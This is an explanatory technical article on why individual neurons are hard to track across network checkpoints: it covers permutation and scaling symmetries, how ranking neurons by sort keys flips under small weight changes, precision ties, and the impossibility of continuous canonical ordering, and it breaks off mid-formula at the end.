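# Why neuron identity is unstable under small weight changes, and what that means for tracking individual neurons

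## What it means for a neuron to be the same neuron

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units called neurons. Neuron identity is the question of which neuron in one set of network weights corresponds to which neuron in another. It matters mostly in interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by examining their internal parts. For example, a researcher might find a neuron that responds to French text, record its position, and later look for it in a newer save of the model or a fine-tuned copy. The neuron at that position may still respond to French, or it may respond to something else. If the researcher sorts neurons by activity, the neuron's place in the list may also change even though the network has barely changed. A change in what a neuron responds to is different from a change in its place in a list, and a layer of two neurons is enough to show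 the difference.

### A layer with two neurons

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by an incoming weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the pre-activation, z = w·x + b. An activation function then turns z into the neuron's output, its activation. The simplest one in wide use is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The next layer multiplies the activation by outgoing weights. Here, "neuron" means the incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together.

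Take two neurons, A and B, that read two inputs and feed one output:

$$y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5) \;-\; 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(6x_1 - 8x_2 + 5)$$

Neuron A has incoming weights (3, 4), bias −5 and outgoing weight 2. Its boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, where its pre-activation is zero (with more inputs, the boundary is a hyperplane). A is active on one side of the line and contributes nothing on the other. At the input (2, 1), A has pre-activation 5 and neuron B, whose outgoing weight is −2, has pre-activation 9, so the output is 10 − 18 = −8. At (1, 2), A has pre-activation 6 and B is off, so the output is 12.

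The table below gives four ways to store this layer. Each entry lists a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight. The index is the neuron's position in the file.

| Version | Index 1 | Index 2 | Output at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A: (3, 4), −5, 2 | B: (6, −8), 5, −2 | 10 − 18 = −8 |
| Swapped | B: (6, −8), 5, −2 | A: (3, 4), −5, 2 | −18 + 10 = −8 |
| A rescaled by 4 | A: (12, 16), −20, 0.5 | B: (6, −8), 5, −2 | 10 − 18 = −8 |
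| Both at unit length | A: (0.6, 0.8), −1, 10 | B: (0.6, −0.8), 0.5, −20 | 10 − 18 = −8 |

The swap leaves the output unchanged because the output is a sum, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The outgoing weights have to move too. If only the incoming weights and biases traded places, the output at (2, 1) would be +8. This invariance to reordering neurons is called permutation symmetry, and it holds for any activation function, as *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) notes in a survey of such invariances. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings that all compute the same function, so a layer of ten has 3,628,800.

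Rescaling works because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. If A's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by 4 and its outgoing weight is divided by 4, the two changes cancel at every input. A negative factor doesn't work, because A would then output zero at (2, 1), and no outgoing weight could turn that zero back into 10. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts this scaling symmetry as one free positive number per hidden neuron, in addition to the d! orderings.

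Rescaling can change how neurons rank by weight size without changing the network's output. In the original network, the length (norm) of A's incoming weights is 5 and B's is 10, so B ranks higher. After the rescaling, A's norm is 20, so A ranks higher.

The usual remedy is to normalise, as in the last row of the table. In *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, Kutomanov (2026) describes a procedure that divides each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the norm of the incoming weights, then multiplies its outgoing weights by that norm. The procedure is repeated layer by layer but leaves the output layer unchanged, because no later layer can compensate for the rescaling. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero has no boundary and needs separate treatment.

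After normalisation, the weights give the direction the boundary faces, and the size of the bias is the boundary's distance from the origin, which is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. At the origin the pre-activation equals the bias, so a positive bias puts the origin on the active side. Kutomanov's text has this sign rule backwards.

Training may not settle a neuron's scale, even with weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights that differs between rescaled copies. Leaving out the bias, neuron A has a penalty of 29 in its original form and about 400 after rescaling by 4, and the best scale would lower it to 20. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) trained a 392-parameter image classifier with weight decay in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, and it never reached the scaling with the lowest penalty. At least in that small network, a raw weight norm was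 still partly arbitrary.

ReLU networks can have symmetries beyond permutation and scaling. For example, a neuron in the second ReLU layer never fires if its incoming weights and bias are all negative, because its inputs are never below zero. Its outgoing weights can then take any value without changing the network's output. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) studies such extra symmetries and proves that a set of parameters with positive volume has none of them. For the neurons that people want to track, which do fire, permutation and scaling are the symmetries that matter.

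### Gated layers in current transformers

Few recent language models use plain ReLU layers. Older transformers often use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that lacks the scaling property, so *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) finds only permutation symmetry there. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models use gated layers. In the common SwiGLU variant, neuron j computes

$$h_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)$$

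and the layer adds h_j times a vector of outgoing weights d_j to its output. SiLU is another smooth curve, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A gated neuron thus has two sets of incoming weights, the gate g_j and the linear branch u_j, and two hyperplanes on which a pre-activation is zero.

Permuting the neurons in a gated layer still leaves its output unchanged, provided that each neuron's gate weights, linear-branch weights and outgoing weights move together, as *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) shows for the whole family of gated layers. Rescaling still works only on the linear branch, where multiplying u_j by c and dividing d_j by c leaves the output the same. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that this doesn't work for the gate, because SiLU's output isn't proportional to its input. SiLU(1) is 0.73, while SiLU(2) is 1.76, more than twice as much.

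Unlike with ReLU, the factor c can be negative on the linear branch, because no nonlinearity is applied to u_j·x. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, accordingly allow any nonzero factor. With c = −1, h_j changes sign on every input and the outgoing weights change sign to match, so the neuron's contribution to the layer stays the same. But anyone who describes neurons by the texts on which they are most active would now pick the texts that previously gave the lowest activations. Scaling the linear branch's weights to unit length therefore isn't enough, and the sign must also be fixed, for example by making the largest-magnitude weight positive.

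### Index, rank and function

Researchers name neurons in three ways.

A name by index gives the storage position: "neuron 1 of layer 5". It costs nothing and is never ambiguous within one file.

A neuron can be named by its rank in a sorted list, such as the neuron with the third-largest bias. The value that decides the order is the sort key. Kutomanov's survey of ordering methods lists the normalised bias, the mean or variance of the activation over a dataset, the share of inputs on which the neuron fires, and entry-by-entry comparison of the weights, as in dictionary ordering. Unlike indices, ranks don't change when the neurons in the file are permuted, provided the sort key doesn't depend on storage order and there are no exact ties. But a rank also depends on the other neurons, so a neuron can lose third place without changing if another overtakes it.

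Naming a neuron by function means describing what it responds to and what it causes. Kutomanov characterises a ReLU neuron by its activation region, the set of inputs on which it is active. For A, this is every point with 3x₁ + 4x₂ > 5, and neither swapping nor rescaling changes it. But the region doesn't describe the neuron's effect on the output. Two neurons with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights respond to identical inputs but push the output in opposite directions, so a full description of a ReLU neuron also needs its normalised outgoing weights.

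When researchers call two neurons "the same neuron", they usually mean that the two have the same function. Of the three ways to identify a neuron, function takes the most work to check. Functional similarity also comes in degrees, so researchers have to choose how similar two neurons must be to count as the same.

### What a training step does to a neuron

Training changes weights in small steps. Gradient descent computes how the loss (the measure of error) depends on each weight and moves that weight slightly downhill:

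$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}$$

Here η is the learning rate. The rule writes neuron j's new weights back to index j and never swaps two positions. The same is true of Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, which handles each coordinate separately, according to *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024). So when a sorted list changes order between two steps of one run, the neurons keep their indices and only their labels in the list change.

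Suppose two neurons have mean activations of 0.5000 and 0.5001, and one training step adds 0.0002 to the smaller value. If neurons are sorted by mean activation, these two swap ranks, even though their indices don't change and both behave as before to about three decimal places.

Conversely, a neuron can keep its index and its rank by norm while losing its function. Suppose training gradually turns neuron A's incoming weights from (3, 4) to (4, −3). Its index is still 1 and its norm is still 5, so its rank by norm doesn't change. But the new weights are at right angles to the old ones, and at the input (1, 2), A's pre-activation falls from 6 to −7, which makes it inactive.

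*Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (Yang, Poggio and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on how much one training step can change the distance between two neurons, treating each neuron as the vector of its incoming and outgoing weights. The new distance is between 1 − ηK and 1 + ηK times the old one, where η is the learning rate and K measures how quickly the updates change as the weights change. For plain gradient descent, K is the largest curvature of the loss. With ηK = 0.1, two neurons at distance 1 end up between 0.9 and 1.1 apart. As long as ηK is below 1, two distinct neurons cannot merge. Above 1, they can merge, but identical neurons still cannot separate, because they receive identical updates.

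Under this bound, two neurons could still slowly trade roles over thousands of steps by moving around each other in a space of many dimensions. Each would keep its index but change its behaviour. A change in a neuron's rank over a long stretch of training therefore doesn't show whether its behaviour also changed, which can only be determined by examining the function it computes.

Swapped copies also stay swapped copies when trained on the same data. Rescaled copies compute the same function before a plain gradient step but generally compute different functions after it. In the version with A rescaled by 4, the gradient for the incoming weights is a quarter as large and the gradient for the outgoing weight is four times as large. Converted back to the original scale, the step moves the incoming weights a sixteenth as far and the outgoing weight sixteen times as far. *Same Function, Different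 Trajectory* (2026) argues that no standard optimiser prevents this divergence in transformers.

### Where the names come apart

How much an index or a rank is worth depends on how the two sets of weights are related.

| Comparison | Index | Rank | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints (saved weights) of one run | Same neuron throughout | Can jump between close sort keys | Can drift |
| Fine-tuned copy | Inherited from the original | Can jump | Can drift with the new training |
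| Quantized copy (weights rounded to save memory) | Inherited | Rounding can create exact ties | Changes by the rounding error |
| Two runs from one checkpoint | Common ancestor | Can jump in either run | Drifts separately in each run |
| Two runs from different seeds | No shared meaning | Comparable only if the layers have similar neurons | A counterpart may not exist |
| File with reordered neurons | Wrong until one knows the permutation | Unchanged, apart from ties | Unchanged |

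An index fails completely only in the row on different seeds (different random starting weights). Laurent and colleagues illustrate this with networks of two hidden neurons, which they trained on simple data to collect 10,000 sets of weights. When they plotted the two outgoing weights against each other, the most common solution appeared twice, as mirror images. The networks had found the same pair of neurons, but chance had decided which one was at index 1. In larger networks, a neuron may have no clear counterpart in another network, so researchers pair neurons by similarity, which is also uncertain.

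The best available numbers for models with a common ancestor come from *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026), a single-author preprint. Sweeney matched coordinates between base models and their fine-tuned or further-trained descendants by similarity of activation, and 96.2% to 100% of coordinates matched the same index in the other model. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, every coordinate matched the same index in the model's true parent, but only 0.2% did so in Qwen2-1.5B, which comes from a separate pretraining run.

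These figures are for the residual stream, the shared vector that every transformer layer reads from and adds to, not for hidden neurons. Hidden neurons inherit their storage positions in the same way, so a similar result seems likely, but these measurements don't establish it.

Reordering the neurons in a weight file has a practical use in compression. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) searches through permutations and rescalings of gated layers for the version that takes up the fewest bytes. In its toy example, rescaling cuts the distinct values in two matrices from six to two without changing their product. *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression* (2026) also uses permutations of feed-forward neurons. If a compression tool stores the permuted weights, a list of neuron indices made for the original file will refer to the wrong neurons, and no test of the model's outputs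 will reveal the error.

Sweeney permuted the hidden neurons in a layer of BERT, an older language model in which earlier work had identified "knowledge neurons" linked to particular facts. The layer's output changed by about 0.00003, which is numerical noise, but none of the indices listed for the knowledge neurons was still correct.

Sweeney proves that the neurons of two networks cannot be matched from input–output behaviour alone. Permuting the neurons in one network changes the correct pairing but not the network's behaviour, so a rule that uses only behaviour would return the same pairing as before, which is now wrong. Recovering the correct pairing requires either a record of the permutation or access to the internal weights and activations.

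## How near-tied sort keys reorder neurons

Reordering the neurons in a weight file doesn't change their ranks under a sort key, so sorting seems like an easy way to compare two layers without a record of the permutation. A rule that gives every reordered copy of a layer the same neuron order is called a canonical ordering. Laurent and colleagues use one to define a standard copy of a network, scaling its neurons to unit length and sorting them.

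Sorting can order the neurons differently when the two networks are nearly identical instead of exactly identical. A sort depends only on which of two keys is larger, so a difference of 0.0001 counts as much as a difference of 10. Two keys are near-tied when the gap between them is no larger than the change a perturbation causes, so the perturbation can put them in either order. Kutomanov calls this instability the main drawback of ordering methods but doesn't measure it. A short calculation gives its size from how far each key moves.

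### What a small weight change does to each key

Suppose training adds a small vector δ to a neuron's incoming weights w and a small number β to its bias b. To a first approximation, the common sort keys change as follows.

| Sort key | Change in the key | Where ties come from |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic (dictionary) order of weights | The change in the first weight | Rounded weights |
| Normalised bias, b/‖w‖ | β/‖w‖ − b(w·δ)/‖w‖³ | Layers without biases |
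| Weight norm, ‖w‖ | w·δ/‖w‖, the part of δ that lies along w | Weights scaled to unit length |
| Largest weight in absolute value | The change in that one weight | Rounded weights |
| Mean activation | The average change in the neuron's output | Neurons that never fire |
| Activation variance | Twice the covariance between the output and its change | Neurons that never fire |
| Firing frequency | 1/M for each of M inputs that crosses the boundary | Few possible values |

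Dictionary order compares two neurons' second weights only if their first weights are exactly equal. Unrounded first weights are almost never equal, so this is in effect a sort by one weight out of thousands. Rounding makes the order even less stable. If the weights can take only 16 values, equally often, 4,096 neurons fall into 16 blocks of about 256 that share a first weight, and the second weight determines the order within each block. When a neuron's first weight moves by one rounding step, the neuron moves to the next block, about 256 places away.

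Sorting by weight norm or by largest weight reorders more neurons than sorting by the first weight, at least for random weights, even though the norm draws on every weight. Take a layer with 4,096 inputs whose weights are independent normal numbers with standard deviation σ, and change every weight at random by about 0.01σ. The first weight moves by 0.01σ and varies between neurons by σ, a ratio of 0.01. The norm also moves by about 0.01σ, because only the part of the change along w affects the norm. Each norm is about 64σ, but norms vary between neurons by only about 0.7σ, so the ratio is 0.014. The largest weight varies between neurons by about 0.3σ, which gives a ratio of about 0.03.

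The norm also has the scaling problem described earlier, and once the neurons are scaled to unit length, all norms are 1. Researchers can instead rank neurons by size using the incoming norm times the outgoing norm. In the two-neuron example, this product is 10 for A and 20 for B in all four versions of the layer.

The normalised bias has no scaling problem, but the gated layers of Llama-type models have no biases, so every neuron ties at zero.

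Activation keys can change even when a neuron's own weights stay fixed, because changes in earlier layers alter its inputs. Kutomanov attributes the instability of these keys largely to inputs near a neuron's boundary. For ReLU neurons, this explanation fits the firing frequency much better than the mean activation. If a pre-activation falls from 0.001 to −0.001 on one of 10,000 inputs, the firing frequency drops by 0.0001, but the mean activation drops by only 0.0000001 because the output was already close to zero. The variance depends mostly on the neuron's strongest activations, so a few rare inputs can determine the neuron's rank.

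Another way to sort a layer is by its neurons' responses to a single input. *Find the Lady* (2023) describes an attempt to recover the order of permuted neurons by learning an input for which the neurons' outputs would reveal their ranking. The approach was "very sensitive to any minor perturbation" of the model.

### How often a pair changes order

Suppose the sort keys in a layer are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the weight change adds independent normal noise with standard deviation t to each key. For any two neurons, let D be the difference between their keys before the change and E the difference between their noise terms. D has variance 2s², and E has variance 2t². The neurons change order when D and D + E have opposite signs.

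Now divide D by √2·s and E by √2·t. The results, u and v, are independent standard normal numbers, and the pair changes order when u and su + tv have opposite signs. Plotted in a plane, the point (u, v) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the probability is just a share of the full circle. The lines u = 0 and su + tv = 0 cross at the angle arctan(t/s). The order flips when the point falls in one of the two opposite wedges between them, which together take up 2·arctan(t/s) out of 2π:

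$$P(\text{flip}) = \frac{\arctan(t/s)}{\pi} \approx \frac{t}{\pi s} \quad \text{for small } t/s$$

In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a change that moves each key by a thousandth of the spread (t/s = 0.001) flips a given pair with probability 0.00032. The layer has 8,386,560 pairs, so about 2,670 of them end up inverted. Each inverted pair involves two neurons, so a neuron belongs to 1.3 inverted pairs on average.

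The flip probability depends on whether the keys cluster, but the keys don't have to be normally distributed. For small t, the flip probability is the probability density, at zero, of the difference between two keys, multiplied by the average size of the noise difference. Keys spread evenly over an interval would flip only about 2% more often than normally distributed keys with the same standard deviation.

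### Why a high rank correlation hides the swaps

Researchers often compare two rankings with Kendall's tau, which equals one minus twice the share of pairs whose order differs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For the same layer of 4,096 neurons, the formula gives:

| t/s | Inverted pairs | Swaps per neuron | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 267 | 0.13 | 0.99994 |
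| 0.001 | 2,670 | 1.3 | 0.9994 |
| 0.01 | 26,700 | 13 | 0.994 |
| 0.1 | 266,000 | 130 | 0.937 |

At a tau of 0.994, the average neuron has swapped order with 13 others. Tau is still close to 1 because most pairs are too far apart in the ranking to swap. The average number of swaps per neuron is (N − 1)(1 − τ)/2 for a layer of N neurons, so at the same tau, a layer four times as wide has about four times as many swaps per neuron.

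Tau also doesn't measure the share of neurons that kept their exact rank. With t/s = 0.001 and nearby keys scattered at random, the calculated share is about 38%, so more than 60% of the rank labels now refer to a different neuron even though tau is 0.9994.

Neurons change rank most often in the middle of the ranking, where the keys are densest. A neuron with an average key takes part in about 1.8 swaps and has roughly a one-in-four chance of keeping its exact rank. The expected number of swaps falls to 0.25 at two standard deviations from the mean and 0.02 at three.

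Hall and Miller studied the same pattern in rankings of universities, genes and schools (*Modeling the variability of rankings*, 2010). In one university ranking, Harvard came first every year from 2005 to 2008, while New York University came 56th, 43rd, 49th and 40th. Noise reorders the middle of a ranking more easily because the scores there are bunched together, while scores at the extremes tend to be far enough apart to keep their order.

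They also prove that, for normally distributed scores, the number of top ranks that are all correct grows no faster than about the fourth root of the number of observations averaged into each score, and hardly depends on how many items are ranked. Averaging n observations shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so for neurons the limit is roughly the square root of s/t, or about 30 when t/s = 0.001. The theorem doesn't fix the constant, but a direct calculation for 4,096 neurons gives a similar figure. The top ten all keep their exact ranks about 90% of the time, and the top thirty a little under half the time.

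This protection depends on the distribution having a tail. Hall and Miller show that when scores have a hard limit, the extremes may be as crowded as the middle, and even first place can be unreliable. Firing frequency is limited to between 0 and 1, so in a layer where many neurons almost never fire, "the least active neuron" is one of the least reliable labels.

### How close neighbouring keys are

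Such a small change matters because the gaps between adjacent keys can be even smaller. *Poisson limits for empirical point processes* (Dabrowski, Ivanoff and Kulik, 2018) proves that, near a given point of a distribution, the values in a large sample scatter like a Poisson process, the standard model of events that happen independently at random. The gaps between neighbours then follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/(N·f), where f is the probability density of the keys at that point. In the middle of a normal distribution, the mean gap is about 2.5s/N. For 4,096 neurons that is 0.0006s, which is smaller than the noise of 0.001s in the example.

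Exponentially distributed gaps can also be arbitrarily close to zero. Short gaps are more common than long ones, and about a tenth of all gaps are shorter than a tenth of the mean.

The smallest gap between sort keys in a layer is much smaller than the average gap. For n keys drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap is 1/(n + 1) and the expected smallest gap is 1/(n + 1)², counting the gaps at the two ends (Pinelis, 2019, *Order statistics on the spacings between order statistics for the uniform distribution*). Doubling the width of a layer therefore roughly halves the average gap but divides the smallest one by about four.

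For normal keys, the chance that two given keys lie within a small distance d of each other is d/(√π·s). With about N²/2 pairs, the expected number of such close pairs is N²d/(2√π·s). Close pairs occur almost independently, so the chance that there are none is e raised to minus that number, and averaging over d gives

$$E[\text{smallest gap}] \approx \frac{2\sqrt{\pi}\,s}{N^2} \approx \frac{3.5\,s}{N^2}$$

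For 4,096 neurons this is 0.0000002s. The same argument gives 1/N² for uniform keys, which agrees with Pinelis. The smallest gap also varies a lot from layer to layer. *On the Approximation of Kernel functions* (2024) derives the exact density of this gap for uniform keys, which implies that about one layer in ten has a smallest gap below a tenth of the expected value.

### Number formats and exact ties

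Gaps this small are close to the limit of float32 precision. Float32 stores 24 significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.00000012 apart. If the keys have a spread of 1, the expected smallest gap is about twice that.

Float32 distinguishes keys less well when they are large compared with their spread. Suppose the weight norms in a layer are around 5 with a spread of 0.1. Float32 numbers between 4 and 8 are 0.00000048 apart, which is more than twenty times the expected smallest gap in this layer, so about 11 pairs of neurons should have exactly the same stored norm.

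Rounding can reorder neurons even when no weight changes. To compute a mean activation, a program adds up thousands of numbers and rounds along the way, so the last digits depend on the order of the additions. A different batch size or graphics card can change that order and so swap neurons whose means are nearly equal.

Sort keys often tie in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for language-model weights. The format keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart. If 4,096 keys are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 1,230 of them have an absolute value between 0.5 and 1, but bfloat16 has only 256 numbers in that range, counting both signs, so many of those keys must tie. Converting the weights to float32 before computing a norm avoids most of these ties, because the norm combines many weights. The conversion doesn't help when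 the key is a single stored number, such as a bias or the first weight.

Firing frequency also produces ties, because it can take only 10,001 values when measured on 10,000 inputs. If every neuron fires on at most 10% of the inputs, 4,096 neurons have to share 1,001 values.

A sorting program still has to put tied neurons in some order. A stable sort keeps them in the order in which the file stores them, while other algorithms may rearrange them. But the canonical ordering was supposed to remove any dependence on storage order. A stable sort can leave two permuted copies of a layer with ties in different orders, even though they compute the same function.

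Within one training run this does little harm, because all checkpoints share the same indices. To compare neurons between files, a researcher needs a second key that doesn't depend on storage order, such as the normalised outgoing weights. Two neurons with all the same weights are interchangeable, so their order doesn't matter. Laurent and colleagues leave strongly quantised weights, where ties are common, to future work.

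### When the changes are shared or the keys are clustered

The flip formula assumes that every key moves independently, but real weight changes often move many keys together. Adding the same amount to every key, or multiplying every key by the same positive number, leaves their order unchanged. Weight decay on its own, for instance, shrinks all weights in a layer by the same factor each step, so it doesn't change a ranking by norm. Hall and Miller note that, for rankings in general, noise that is identical for all items doesn't change the order, and independent noise is the hardest case.

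If the changes to any two keys are partly shared, with correlation ρ, the difference between those changes has variance 2t²(1 − ρ), so t in the formula becomes t√(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves the number of swaps. A sensible estimate of t therefore leaves out any shift or rescaling shared by the whole layer. Near-duplicate neurons also swap less often than their close keys would suggest, because they receive nearly the same updates. But two neurons with the same mean activation can respond to entirely different inputs, and there's no general reason to expect the keys of such neurons to move together.

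Clustered keys, by contrast, increase the number of inverted pairs. Suppose half the neurons in the 4,096-neuron layer have keys clustered around the mean with a tenth of the usual spread, while the noise stays the same. The number of inverted pairs then rises from 2,670 to about 9,200.

Weight norms are a likely place for such clusters. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, analyse the balance between gradient updates, which lengthen a neuron's weight vector, and weight decay, which shortens it. For AdamW, a widely used form of Adam with separate weight decay, they predict that the norm settles near

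$$\|w\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{\eta\, C}{2\lambda}}$$

where η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and C the number of incoming weights. Nothing in this formula differs between the neurons of one layer. With a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 and 4,096 inputs, all of them should approach a norm of about 2.5. For plain gradient descent with momentum, by contrast, the predicted norm also depends on the size of the gradients, which can differ between neurons.

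The derivation treats training as a random walk and assumes that a neuron's scale has no effect on the loss, which normalisation guarantees only in some networks. It also predicts the average norm, not the spread across neurons. Even so, it's a reason to distrust rankings by weight norm in models trained for a long time with AdamW.

Activation keys have one more source of noise, the choice of inputs. Suppose a neuron's activation varies from input to input about as much as mean activations vary from neuron to neuron. A mean over 10,000 inputs then has an error of about 0.01s. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, two different samples of 10,000 inputs would produce about 18 swaps per neuron, even in the same network. Using the same inputs for two checkpoints cancels most of this error, because each neuron's mean is off by almost the same amount both times.

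### Top-k lists and cut-offs

Researchers usually need only part of a ranking, such as the 100 most active neurons or all neurons above some threshold. This selection changes only when a neuron crosses the cutoff, so swaps elsewhere in the ranking don't affect it.

In the example with t/s = 0.001, about seven pairs within the top 100 change order, but the chance that the set of 100 neurons changes is only about one in eight. Even when the cutoff falls in the crowded middle, at the top 2,048 neurons, fewer than one of them is replaced on average. It is therefore much safer to say that a neuron is among the 100 most active than to give its exact rank.

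This only holds while the noise is small. Hall and Miller resampled data on 2,000 genes, ranked by how strongly each was linked to colon tumours. With 62 observations, about 2% of the resamples had the right set of top four genes, and 25% had the right top gene. With 250 observations, the figures were 19% and 49%.

When all keys shift by the same amount, top-k lists stay the same, but the set of neurons that pass a fixed threshold can change. If every mean activation rises by a tenth of the spread, the ranking doesn't change, but about 163 more of the 4,096 neurons pass a threshold set at the layer's old average. However, whether a neuron passes a fixed threshold depends only on its own key, so changes in other neurons can't remove it from the list.

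How safe a top-k list is depends on its margin, the gap between the keys at ranks k and k + 1. The noise difference between two neurons has a standard deviation of √2·t, so with a margin of about 4t, those two neurons have roughly a one in 400 chance of trading places. Such margins are rare in the middle of a wide layer's ranking but common near the top, where you can often find one by moving the cut a few places up or down.

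## Why no sorting rule can avoid the jumps

Moving a cutoff to a wide gap avoids some near-ties, but no sort key can avoid them all. Each neuron is a whole list of weights, and a sort orders these lists by a single number.

### Sorted numbers and sorted neurons

Sorting plain numbers causes no jumps. If two keys are 0.599 and 0.600 and the smaller one rises to 0.601, the sorted list goes from (0.599, 0.600) to (0.600, 0.601). The two keys have changed places, but each entry has moved by only 0.001. As Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026) note in *When and How to Canonize*, a sorted list of numbers never moves further than the numbers themselves.

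Sorted neurons behave differently. When neurons A and B from the two-neuron layer are scaled to unit length, both have a first weight of 0.6, so they tie on the first weight in dictionary order. The table shows what happens when A's incoming weights turn slightly, from just below the tie to just above it. Each entry lists the incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Output at (2, 1) |
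|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the tie | A: (0.599, 0.801), −1, 10 | B: (0.6, −0.8), 0.5, −20 | −8.01 |
| Just after the tie | B: (0.6, −0.8), 0.5, −20 | A: (0.601, 0.799), −1, 10 | −7.99 |

Before sorting, no weight has changed by more than 0.002, and the output has barely changed. But after sorting, the outgoing weight in position 1 has gone from 10 to −20, and the second incoming weight from 0.801 to −0.8. The first incoming weights are the sort keys, so they change smoothly through the tie. The other weights can jump, because two neurons with equal keys can differ in everything else. Adding a second key to break ties doesn't prevent this, because it only sets the order at the exact tie, and the jump is between the two sides of the tie.

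### The impossibility theorem

In *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove that every canonical ordering, meaning a rule that puts all reordered copies of a set of vectors into the same order, is discontinuous somewhere when there are two or more vectors with two or more entries each. They credit a 2020 paper by Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett with first observing this for permutations.

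Every neuron meets the condition, because its incoming and outgoing weights give it at least two entries. The theorem covers any procedure that computes an order from the weights, including a learned one, not just sorting by a key.

Two vectors are enough to see why. Let neuron P have the weights (1, 0) and neuron Q the weights (−1, 0), and turn both around the origin by the same angle θ:

$$P = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta), \qquad Q = (-\cos\theta, -\sin\theta)$$

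After half a turn, P is at (−1, 0) and Q is at (1, 0). They have swapped places, so the unordered pair is the same as it was at the start.

Suppose a continuous rule puts P first at the start. At every angle, either P or Q comes first, and they are always a distance of 2 apart, so switching would make the vector in first place jump by 2. A continuous rule can't do that, so P is still first at the end, when it is at (−1, 0). The rule has therefore ordered the same unordered pair in two different ways, with (1, 0) first at the start and (−1, 0) first at the end, which a canonical ordering must not do.

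The argument fails for single numbers. The numbers 1 and −1 can't exchange places on a line without being equal at some moment, and at that moment the two orderings are identical, so a rule can switch between them without a jump. In two or more dimensions, vectors can exchange places without ever being equal, by going around each other.

Choosing another sort key only moves the jump. Sorting by the first weight puts it at 90°, and sorting by the sum of the two weights puts it at 135°. Any continuous key has a tie somewhere on the way, because P's key minus Q's key has opposite signs at the start and the end, so it passes through zero. Scaling the neurons to unit length first, as Laurent and colleagues do, doesn't help, because P and Q already have length 1 throughout.

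For larger layers, Dym and colleagues show that any set of distinct vectors can be moved to one standard arrangement along two straight lines without any two vectors meeting. A continuous rule can't change its permutation anywhere along such a path, so it would have to apply the same permutation to every layer. But applying the same permutation to two copies of a layer stored in different orders leaves them in different orders. This contradiction arises even when all the neurons in a layer are distinct.

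### Labels that depend on the path

Attaching labels to P and Q at the start and keeping them as the weights change avoids any jumps. If P is "neuron 1" at the start, it is still neuron 1 after the half turn, now with the weights (−1, 0). If neither neuron had moved, neuron 1 would have the weights (1, 0). Both cases end in the same layer, apart from storage order, but with the labels exchanged.

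A carried label, such as a neuron's index within one training run, therefore depends on the path as well as the final weights. A label computed from the final weights alone, such as a rank, doesn't depend on the path, but it has to jump somewhere. The theorem rules out a label that avoids both problems for all layers.

The same half turn looks different under the two kinds of label. Suppose it happens in 180 steps of one degree. With carried labels, neuron 1 moves by 0.017 at each step and ends with the opposite weights, so what it does has gradually changed. If we instead rank the neurons by first weight, largest first, the top-ranked neuron has the weights (1, 0) at both the start and the end, with 179 small steps and one jump of about 2 in between. The jump is a change of label, added to the same gradual change that the carried labels show. Comparing only the first and last ranked lists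 would show no change.

Two runs could start from the same checkpoint and take different routes to layers that differ only in the order in which their neurons are stored. Comparing these layers index by index would then show large differences, even though the networks compute the same function and no neuron was mislabelled during either run.

### How badly dictionary order fails

The theorem guarantees at least one jump but doesn't determine how bad the jumps are. For dictionary order, they can be as bad as possible. Sverdlov and colleagues consider a layer of n ≥ 2 neurons, each with at least two weights, in which all the first weights are equal but no two neurons are identical. At such a layer, dictionary order has n! partial limits, meaning that layers arbitrarily close to this one can sort into any of the n! possible orders. This happens because arbitrarily small changes to the first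 weights can rank the neurons in any order.

The first weights in an unrounded layer will almost never all be equal, but rounding can make many of them equal. In the earlier example with 16 possible values, blocks of about 256 neurons share a first weight, and tiny changes to those weights could put the neurons within each block in any order.

Their other result doesn't depend on hitting such a tie. It concerns the covering number, which is how many balls of a given radius it takes to cover a set. A good canonical ordering should lower this number, because it replaces all the reordered copies of a layer with a single one. They let every weight range from 0 to 1 and measure distance by the largest difference in any single weight. For n vectors of d weights and a radius ε = 1/(2k), where k is a whole number and k, n and d are all at least 2, the dictionary-sorted layers need at least

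$$\left(\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-1)n+1}$$

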